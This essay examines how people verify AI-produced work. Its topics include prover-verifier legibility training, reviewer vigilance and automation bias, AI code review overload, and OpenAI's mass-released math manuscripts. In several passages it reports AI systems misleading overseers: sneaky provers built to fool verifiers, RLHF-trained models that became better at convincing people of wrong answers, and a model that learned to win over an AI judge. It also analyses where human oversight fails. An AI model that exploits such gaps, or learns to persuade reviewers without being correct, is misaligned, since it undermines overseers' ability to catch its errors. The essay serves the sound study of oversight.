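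The sneaky role keeps the training from rewarding solutions that only sound convincing. If a certain style makes wrong solutions convincing, the verifier learns not to trust that style, so the helpful prover has to offer something the sneaky one can't imitate. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it always gives correct and convincing solutions and no sneaky prover of the same kind can fool the verifier. The definition doesn't cover more capable generators, which might still fool the verifier.

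Models trained in this way get fewer answers right than models trained only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The training can still be worthwhile if it helps the validator catch more errors. As an invented example, suppose a generator is wrong 20% of the time, and the validator catches 40% of the wrong results and rejects 10% of the right ones. About 14% of the results the validator accepts are then wrong. If legibility training raises the generator's error rate to 25% but the validator now catches 80% of the wrong results, and still rejects 10% of the right ones, that share falls to about 7%. The validator also accepts fewer correct results, about 68 in every 100 attempts instead of 72.

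The legibility tax is probably largest for breakthroughs. A generator that has to convince a weaker reader has a reason to avoid correct answers it can't explain simply, and the most original results may be among them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training a solver only to be correct, then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that is easy to check without changing the answer.

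Using a translator would let the solver keep its accuracy, but the validator would read the translator's account instead of the original. If the translation omits a doubtful step, the validator may approve an argument that the solver never made. The translator can also simplify a solution only as far as the mathematics or the evidence allows, so a result with no short explanation will still be hard to check.

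## Attention, bias and volume in human review

Even a result that is easy to check can get through unchecked, because someone has to check one result after another all day. The same person catches fewer errors when errors are rare, when the work looks competent, or when there is more of it than they can read, although the earlier examples treated a good validator's catch rate as fixed at 80%.

### Missing what rarely appears

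In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a clock face in steps, and to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. After half an hour they missed more of the double jumps.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People stop searching each image sooner when they rarely find anything.

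A better generator makes errors rarer, so its validator has more of these empty searches. With Wolfe's figures, if a generator improved from 50% wrong to 1% wrong, the share of its results with an error the validator missed would still fall, from 3.5% to 0.3%. But the validator would miss 30% of the remaining errors, while a test on the weaker system would have shown a miss rate of 7%. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that the cost of verifying AI output can therefore rise as the output becomes more accurate.

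According to Naito, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have shown that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI accuracy improves. A simplified example, which is not their model, illustrates this. Suppose that checking a result carefully costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort, and that the employer pays a bonus for each error found. If one result in ten is wrong, a bonus of $50 makes careful checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus has to be $5,000. The employer still pays an average of $5 per result, but each error now costs a hundred times more to catch, so a manager may decide that checking isn't worth it. That would be the right decision for most work, but a bad one where a rare error could do great harm, even if a long record of clean results made it look sensible.

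### Trusting a process that looks reasonable

Relying on a tool that is usually right can be sensible when mistakes do little harm. It becomes automation bias when people pass over evidence that should have made them doubt the answer. They may also overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed this in people using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plan and actions with screenshots, so users can check what it did. The team ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

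In the first study, participants ran three everyday tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only half the people affected noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In a task about ordering a pizza, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two.

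These errors were small but changed the answer, and the trace that should have exposed them was long and repetitive. So in the second study the team summarised the trace in three ways and asked people to judge finished answers. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart drew attention to the plan, but a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

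For the third study, the team built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people used both the new display and the ordinary one to judge answers, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from correct answers, of which they wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

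The catch rate therefore stayed at 54%. Like Recchia's participants, people became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks on the new display contributed, because a requirement got one whenever it was described as met in the agent's trace.

A catch rate from 12 people with about five minutes per task is a poor guide to how well experts would check research. But the participants had advantages that a validator at work lacks. Anybody could have done the tasks unaided with a browser, the participants knew they were looking for errors, and half the answers had one.

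### When training rewards approval

Reviewers' habits can also shape the model they review. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and co-authors asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after this training, and compared their verdicts with the known correct answers. People accepted more of the wrong answers after the training, as the model had become better at convincing them but no better at the tasks.

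Many earlier studies set out to make models misleading and then measured the effect. Wen's team used ordinary training not designed to deceive, which makes the result more worrying because a company could produce the same effect by accident.

The models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with people and current systems. In the closest later result, Kenton's, a model learned to win over an AI judge. That supports the mechanism, though an AI judge may have weaknesses that people don't share. If the effect holds for people, a company that measures its reviewers' catch rate and then trains a model on their approval has to measure the rate again after training.

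### More code than people can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, the sets of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes go into the product. Output per developer approached the target in the tenth month, when the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

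The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automatic review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. But reviewers as a group did more work. If the shares and the growth figure cover the same period, the number of pull requests that drew a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

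The effect on quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects that surface slowly. Another explanation is that human reviewers had seldom caught serious errors before, so the company lost little when they looked less closely.

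Evidence from open-source software, where anyone can propose changes through pull requests, is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, though developers merged them faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. The software company strongly encouraged unlimited AI use, so its figures probably show more change than a typical firm would see.

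Naito cites research from before AI on how patent examiners review applications when they have less time. Examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, and they then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less valid on average. In terms of the residual-error formula, both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate fall.

The AI laboratories expect the same problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts cannot understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam could presumably understand the code, and he has mostly stopped checking it because of volume and habit rather than difficulty.

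### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had 722 new AI-written manuscripts to check at once when OpenAI released them on 6 October 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, and an expert could easily need longer than that to check one.

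Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn the three manuscripts affected by the sign error and revised 14 others. The revisions included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its internal audit, while a later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

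Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manuscripts people have examined since. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof in Lean. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total. This is not an error rate, because it counts only the errors that somebody found in an unknown number of careful readings. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. Andrew Sutherland, who helped certify the Riemann Hypothesis proof, expects most of the rest to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. That would help validators, especially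 if OpenAI included how often the model had claimed a solution that turned out to be false, because they could then estimate how many false claims had gone undetected.

Overload can also make readers reject good work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that, had he received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Deleting unreadable papers is a reasonable way to save time, but a badly written paper can be correct. A proof assistant can check Lean code however badly the paper is written. A validator could therefore run the code first, make sure it proves the main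 theorem, and read only the manuscripts that lack such code.

In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, contrasts AI with tools that mathematicians have absorbed before, such as calculators, which don't generate hundreds of research claims that specialists then have to check.

### The verification gap

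In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Murray reports on an economic model that treats this as a general problem. In "Some Simple Economics of AGI", Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to evaluate, because evaluation depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can check therefore widens as AI improves.

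Competition makes the gap dangerous because a company that checks everything loses ground to one that doesn't. Companies therefore release work before anyone has properly verified it. The errors appear later, and other people bear some of the cost. Total output rises while its quality lags behind, creating what the economists call a "hollow" economy. They warn that using AI to check AI is a "tempting shortcut", because the two may share blind spots.

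The software company fits the first half of this argument well, since its output outgrew its reviewers and it sent the excess to automatic review. The predicted harm has not shown up in its data so far. The argument is also weaker where checking has become easy, as it has for proofs written in Lean. The gap between output and review capacity is a problem for work that a person has to judge, which includes most decisions about whether an AI system is safe.

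Naito expresses the same problem as an inequality. If *V* is the number of results that need review, *L* the time each one takes, and *C* the reviewers' total time, then proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C. Suppose the load V × L grows by a fraction *g* each year and the reviewers' time stays the same. If they start with *s* times as much time as they need, the load overtakes them after

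t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years

If reviewers have twice the time they need and their load grows 30% a year, they can keep up for 2.6 years. Doubling their number gives them only another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% lets the original team keep up for about five years. Hiring can work only if the number of reviewers grows as fast as the load, and nobody can train expert mathematicians or alignment researchers as fast as companies can start new AI agents.

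A more accurate generator doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Naito gives the example of an agency that approves products for public use. With invented numbers, suppose that it receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 20 harmful ones, or 2%. AI then helps applicants submit three times as many, while better screening halves the error rate to 1%. The agency now approves 30 harmful products out of 3,000 applications:

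3 × ½ = 1.5

Each decision is more reliable than before, but the number of harmful products that reach the public rises from 20 to 30. Keeping it at 20 would require the error rate to fall by the same factor as the volume grew, to about 0.67%.

One can object that the agency also approves about three times as many useful products, so the public may be better off. Naito answers that when mistakes cause severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of failures matters. This is convincing for decisions such as whether to release an AI system that people might be unable to control, because good releases couldn't compensate for a disastrous one. It is less convincing for ordinary products, where people accept some harm in exchange for larger benefits.

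The same arithmetic applies to the software company. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in changes they comment on and none in the others. Then 69% of errors get through when they comment on 39% of changes, and 83% get through when they comment on 21%. With 3.1 times as many changes, about 3.7 times as many errors go undetected, unless the AI makes fewer errors per change or the automatic reviewers catch more of them. The company's stable quality figures may mean that one of these happened, but they don't show which.

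### Checking a sample

People who can't check every result can check a random sample. For example, experts could draw 60 of the 400 or so OpenAI manuscripts that lack a Lean proof and read them thoroughly. If they found no serious error, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 5%. Up to about 20 manuscripts could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

Bodkin and colleagues propose applying this idea to the validators themselves. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose a piece of AI research at a company and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display the work but not to answer the questions. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until somebody can.

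The number of random audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If a share *p* of projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of projects would fail, and that 90 are enough if 5% would. By the same formula, it takes about 460 if only 1% would. Random audits are therefore good for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but poor for finding a single important project that people don't understand. The calculation assumes that failures are independent.

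The prospect of an audit may itself make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, and a company's staff might learn to prepare for them instead of understanding the work. To prevent this, the auditors would give little notice and look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it.

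Companies can also plant known errors in the work that reviewers see, which Naito suggests as a way to notice when reviewers start missing more errors. This could also help reviewers stay attentive, because a reviewer who encounters a planted error every day is no longer searching for something that never appears. As with planted flaws in a safety assessment, though, people can plant only errors they can imagine.

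### Reading the riskiest work first

A good ranking makes better use of a validator's time than random selection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are wrong, and a validator has time to read 100 results and catches 80% of the errors they read. A random 100 contains two wrong results on average, and the validator catches 1.6 of them. If a ranking system puts 14 of the 20 wrong results in its top 100, the validator catches about 11. Errors are also seven times as common in the top 100 as in a random 100, so the validator is more likely to stay alert.

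However, six wrong results remain among the 900 that nobody reads. If the validator used 20 readings per batch of 1,000 to check low-ranked results at random, it would take about 690 readings, or about 34 batches, for the sample to have a 99% chance of including even one error. Until the sample included one, the validator would have no sign that the ranking system was missing anything.

AI usually does the ranking, and it may rate errors it can't detect as safe. Jain's fact-checker did this with most of the errors that remained.

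In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed already used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. The survey doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. The interviews suggest that developers with more to review are more likely to use AI for help, so a simple comparison of those who use it and those who don't is weak evidence of whether it works.

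### Making each check cheaper

Better displays could let people check more in the same time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can look ineffective only because the interface hid the evidence they needed. Jain's results support this, since quotations helped people more reliably than verdicts did.

The time saved so far is small compared with the growth in volume. In the third Magentic-UI study, people who correctly spotted an error were about 15% faster with the new display, but the saving across all tasks was only about 5%. At that rate 20 reviewers could do the work of 21, while the software company had 3.1 times as many pull requests. An interface could save far more time by changing the kind of check, for example by running a test the reviewer would otherwise have to imagine, than by only speeding up the same reading.

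A display that speeds up review can also do harm if it raises people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. In the Magentic-UI study, the list of the agent's assumptions was probably the most useful part, because it showed people choices they would not otherwise have noticed. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A display built around those gaps would give readers more to question than a column of green check marks, which mostly encourages them to agree.

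### Producing only what people can check

The remaining option is to slow the generator down. Naito proposes that institutions such as patent offices cap the hours their reviewers spend in each period and limit how much each person can submit. As one precedent, a leading preprint server began limiting each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. Naito would also make long and complicated submissions wait longer, based on features a computer can count, such as pages and references.

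Such a score gives people, or their AI systems, an incentive to pack more into fewer pages. In Naito's simulations, the full scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone, but it usually lost this advantage if submitters learned to exploit the score within about six years. The limit on submissions was the more durable part. These results come from assumed growth rates, not a trial.

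An AI company could apply a cap more easily than a patent office could, because it controls both the generator and the validators. It could start new agent runs only as fast as its staff can examine the results, and let automatic checkers handle whatever they can settle completely. This would reduce its output, and competitors might not accept the same limit. Catalini and his co-authors expect that pressure to push companies the other way. The software company faced the same choice with much less at stake, and it kept its pace by letting work bypass its human reviewers.

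## Choosing the next problem, and keeping the skill to do so

An AI company that produces only as much as its staff can check has to choose its problems carefully, because each one takes up some of their time. Making that choice is direction, the second job in the validator model. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports Terence Tao's view that, as AI makes routine problem-solving easier, choosing the right problem becomes one of the scarce skills. It requires recognising which results matter, which questions are ripe (close enough to existing methods to be worth trying now), and when to give up on an approach.

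### Seeing which results matter

Knowing that a result is correct helps little in choosing the next problem. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois soon developed a theory that shows which equations have such a formula. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. A validator who knew only that both arguments were valid could not have known which one to build on.

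Even experts can take a long time to recognise a good idea. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's Sun-centred model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one. Astronomers who ranked theories by accuracy alone would have dropped the better idea. Patel thinks Copernicus's model survived through a kind of judgement that nobody can fully put into words. That judgement can also mislead. Johannes Kepler, who later discovered that the planets move in ellipses, first thought that five nested regular solids set the distances between their orbits, a theory he found beautiful but which was wrong.

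Understanding a result makes it easier to judge what to try next and when to stop. Will Sawin, who simplified OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, could say where the method would probably stop working. Eric Easley worked out that Claude's method for the zeta zeros cannot get much past 68%, so nobody needs to spend months trying to reach 75% with it.

A person can sometimes choose well without following the work. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to work on the Riemann Hypothesis and got a record result on the zeta zeros instead. Alpöge picked the starting idea for the later proof of the hypothesis, and Claude then took the work further than he could follow. But Sumner chose a problem already known to be important, and Alpöge was an expert in the field. Choosing the next problem is much harder when the choice depends on a result the person doesn't understand.

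### Four thousand problems and one prompt

OpenAI gave its model very little direction to produce the results it released in October. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model worked mostly from a single prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open. It claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems (roughly 9%). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost about the same, OpenAI could have tried the whole list for $400,000 to $4 million. A company that can afford to try every problem doesn't have to judge which ones are ready to be solved.

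It still has to judge which results matter, which is harder when there are hundreds. Leech and colleagues say the release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but that ranking reflects AI judgments of importance.

Mathematicians had already set most of the direction by posing the problems and arguing for decades about which ones were worth solving. Rivalry between AI companies also influenced the choice. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it began using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

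AI may soon pose more of the problems too. In October, China launched an alliance of eight institutions to build specialised AI models for mathematics, including models that generate conjectures, according to The Indian Express. A proof assistant can check proofs of these conjectures, but it can't determine which ones are worth proving.

### The record on prime gaps

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The twin prime conjecture says the same for a distance of 2. By 2014 mathematicians had cut Zhang's figure to 246, where it stayed for 12 years.

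Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) describes how Julia Stadlmann spent about two years combining earlier techniques and, in the summer of 2026, brought the figure down to 240. She published in late August, partly because of reports that OpenAI might be working on something similar. Within three days, the company Axiom Math had built her ideas into its theorem-proving system and reached 212, which mathematicians think is close to what she could have achieved with more time and computing power. OpenAI, which was using GPT-6 Astra on a related question about large gaps, then reached 186.

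Stadlmann found the direction and Axiom's system pushed further along it, which is in effect the division of work that the validator model recommends. But she had no say in the arrangement, and the companies took over before she could explore her own idea. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated", according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*. Willison (2026) quotes his warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" it. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, and that good open problems will become scarce because people are mining them "in a non-renewable fashion".

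He developed the argument on 9 October in a lecture at Caltech called *Math 2.0*. According to the Indian Express, he argued that mathematicians solve problems to serve larger aims, and that chasing solutions without regard to those aims now does the subject lasting damage. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not destinations. People often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution, and a machine that reaches the answer quickly may cut that learning short.

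One objection is that the world also benefits from answers. In *Millennium Pastimes*, Alberto Romero describes a choice between learning ten proofs after the fact and fully developing one, and thinks experts would choose to develop the one. That is plausible for pure mathematics, where much of the value lies in the ideas, but it would make little sense if the ten results were treatments for a disease.

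Tao repeated the lecture's main message at Harvard in November. According to CafeF's *Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học 2.0*, he wants mathematicians to concentrate on posing questions, explaining theorems and directing the tools. At an earlier symposium, covered in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), he suggested testing whether people have absorbed a proof by checking that someone can "give a talk about it and take questions". The Riemann Hypothesis proof would have failed this test on the day Lean certified it.

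Not everyone expects people to keep choosing the problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and is joining OpenAI's safety team, said AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. Many of the other mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* expected AI to complement them, at least in the near future.

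### Chess after 1997

Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes problem, has called the present a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person and an engine working together could beat either one alone. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* describes a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. Kasparov later attributed their win to their skill at coaching the machines to look deeply into the right positions. This is encouraging for the validator model, because the people who directed the machines best were far from the best players.

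The advantage didn't last. Carter says a human partner added nothing after 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat every competitor. He gives no match results to support that date, and a small human contribution would be hard to detect. If nine in ten games between evenly matched entrants ended in a draw, and a human partner added 10 Elo points, raising the expected score from 50% to 51.4%, organisers would need nearly 500 games to distinguish the human's contribution from luck.

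The human partner played as well as ever, but stopped helping once the engine made so few mistakes that the partner's false alarms did more harm than the corrections did good. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move 10% of the time, and its partner corrects half of these but also replaces 1% of the good moves with bad ones. In 1,000 moves, the partner corrects 50 and spoils 9. If the engine errs only 1% of the time, the same partner corrects 5 and spoils about 10, so the team plays worse than the engine would alone. If the engine errs once in 1,000 moves, the partner has to spoil fewer than about one good move in 2,000 to help.

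The same could happen to a scientist who overrules an AI on how to attack a problem. Choosing which problems to attack is different, because researchers also decide what they are searching for, while everyone in chess agrees on what counts as winning. The amateurs in 2005 directed the search for good moves, and they had nothing left to direct once engines searched better without them.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reject the comparison with games partly for this reason. Mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and connect separate fields, and the two philosophers argue that an answer isn't a real solution until people can understand the proof. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, agrees that chess is a limited guide. A month before Alpöge's announcement, he imagined a machine certifying the Riemann Hypothesis and said mathematicians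 would still ask why it was true.

Carter sees a danger in the same difference. A stronger chess engine can't change how the pieces move, but a stronger scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world. A person might then keep the right to choose the next problem without understanding the options. Nobody can prove that person's preferences wrong, but the choices could still be poor.

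### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affects the people left in charge of it. Designers automate an industrial process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may be no better than a beginner in an emergency.

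Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators will not have those skills. If careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread, a profession that stops teaching a skill loses a third of the people who have it within ten years. During that time, the remaining experts can make it look safe to have stopped teaching it.

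She also pointed out that if designers gave a decision to a computer because people couldn't make it well enough, the person monitoring the computer has no good way to tell whether it decided correctly. A validator faces the same difficulty with a breakthrough. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

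Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, extends the argument to university mathematics. The paper distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without redoing the work, from unbounded ones, such as deciding whether a model suits the situation. An unbounded check takes nearly as much competence as producing the answer, and sometimes more. Students build that competence largely by doing the work that AI can now do for them. Relying on people to verify AI may therefore weaken their ability to do it, a problem Osano calls the verification instability.

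A fishery provides the best example. In a standard model, a stock of fish grows fastest when it is at half the size the lake can support, and the largest catch it can replace each year is

H = rK/4

where *r* is the natural growth rate and *K* is the most fish the lake can hold. If *r* is 0.5 a year and *K* is 10,000 tonnes, the answer is 1,250 tonnes, and an AI that reports this has done the arithmetic correctly. But if the true growth rate is 0.4, the stock can replace at most 1,000 tonnes a year, and a steady catch of 1,250 will wipe it out. A student who has worked through the equation knows that the maximum lies on the edge of a collapse and would recommend a lower catch. A student who can only substitute numbers into the formula would approve 1,250.

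Osano proposes that students build the skills for a kind of work before they routinely delegate it, and delegate only what they can verify. One objection is that people also feared calculators, but numeracy survived. Osano replies that students had usually learned the basics first, and that they still had to formulate models and write proofs because calculators could not, whereas generative AI can produce plausible output at every level. The paper has no data of its own, and it leaves open whether people can learn to check work without doing it themselves.

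### Measured losses

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. Students with ordinary access to it scored 48% higher during practice than those without it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without GPT-4. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Osano notes that this is one short study of schoolchildren.

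Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop.

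In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a validator of code most needs. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

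These results cover schoolwork, a visual search and a single programming session. Research validators may lose less skill, because they have much deeper knowledge, or more, because unbounded checks depend on more kinds of skill.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides the best evidence that people can benefit from a machine that outperforms them. Buckmaster credits engines with giving players around the world access to top-level preparation, and Carter says that today's leading grandmasters, who study with engines, are stronger than any previous generation.

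In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues used a method with two main stages to test whether strong players could learn ideas that AlphaZero had discovered for itself.

1. The team searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns that explained why it preferred one plan to another. They kept patterns that a weaker network could learn from a few example positions and that were uncommon in human games.
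2. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns. They then saw AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same patterns.

All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than they had at first. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The study had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the gain. The team had chosen patterns that a weaker network could learn, and AlphaZero may use others that are much harder to teach. Still, these players had spent their lives on chess and apparently learned something new from a machine's moves within a single study.

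The studies support Osano's advice to build a skill before delegating the work. The grandmasters attempted each position before they saw the answer, and the students who got only hints had to do the work themselves. Results were worse when the AI supplied the answer or pointed to the growth first. However, none of these studies was designed to test the effect of order alone.

Chess players also have a safeguard that researchers lack. Tournaments forbid engines, so professionals have to think unaided, and those who stop learning soon lose games. A laboratory could imitate this by asking its validators to attempt some problems before they read the AI's solution. That would take back some of the time saved by delegation, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to drop the practice before cutting anything else.

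Learning from engines has not enabled grandmasters to overrule them. Carter observes that people trust the top engines even when their moves make no sense to anyone. The grandmasters in Schut's study learned from AlphaZero, which was nearly always right, but a validator has to notice when the AI is wrong. The chess evidence therefore supports people's ability to direct AI more than their ability to control it. People who study what AI produces can probably keep understanding enough of it to choose sensible problems. Testing whether they also get better at catching its mistakes would take a different experiment, in which AlphaZero sometimes made bad moves and the grandmasters had to identify them.

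## When approval without verification still counts as oversight

Grandmasters trust engine moves that make no sense to them, and patients take pills prescribed by doctors whose reasoning they couldn't assess. If this reliance is reasonable, a validator might reasonably approve an AI's result without being able to check it. The strongest defence of such reliance comes from a philosopher writing about human experts.

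### Good reasons to believe an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson may not have done the research behind the claim, may lack the talent to do it, and may not understand the expert's reasons. Hardwig gives the example of his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, which he holds without having the evidence himself.

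B's reasons show only that A has done the necessary research. B's finding out about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for *p*. So a chain of people who each trust the next must end with someone who has the evidence.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose 1983 report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 physicists perhaps another 50 person-years, and analysing a third of the data took one group about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the report. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the community knows it. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), he went further in a 1991 paper, calling such trust "blind" but often the only way to acquire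 knowledge in modern science.

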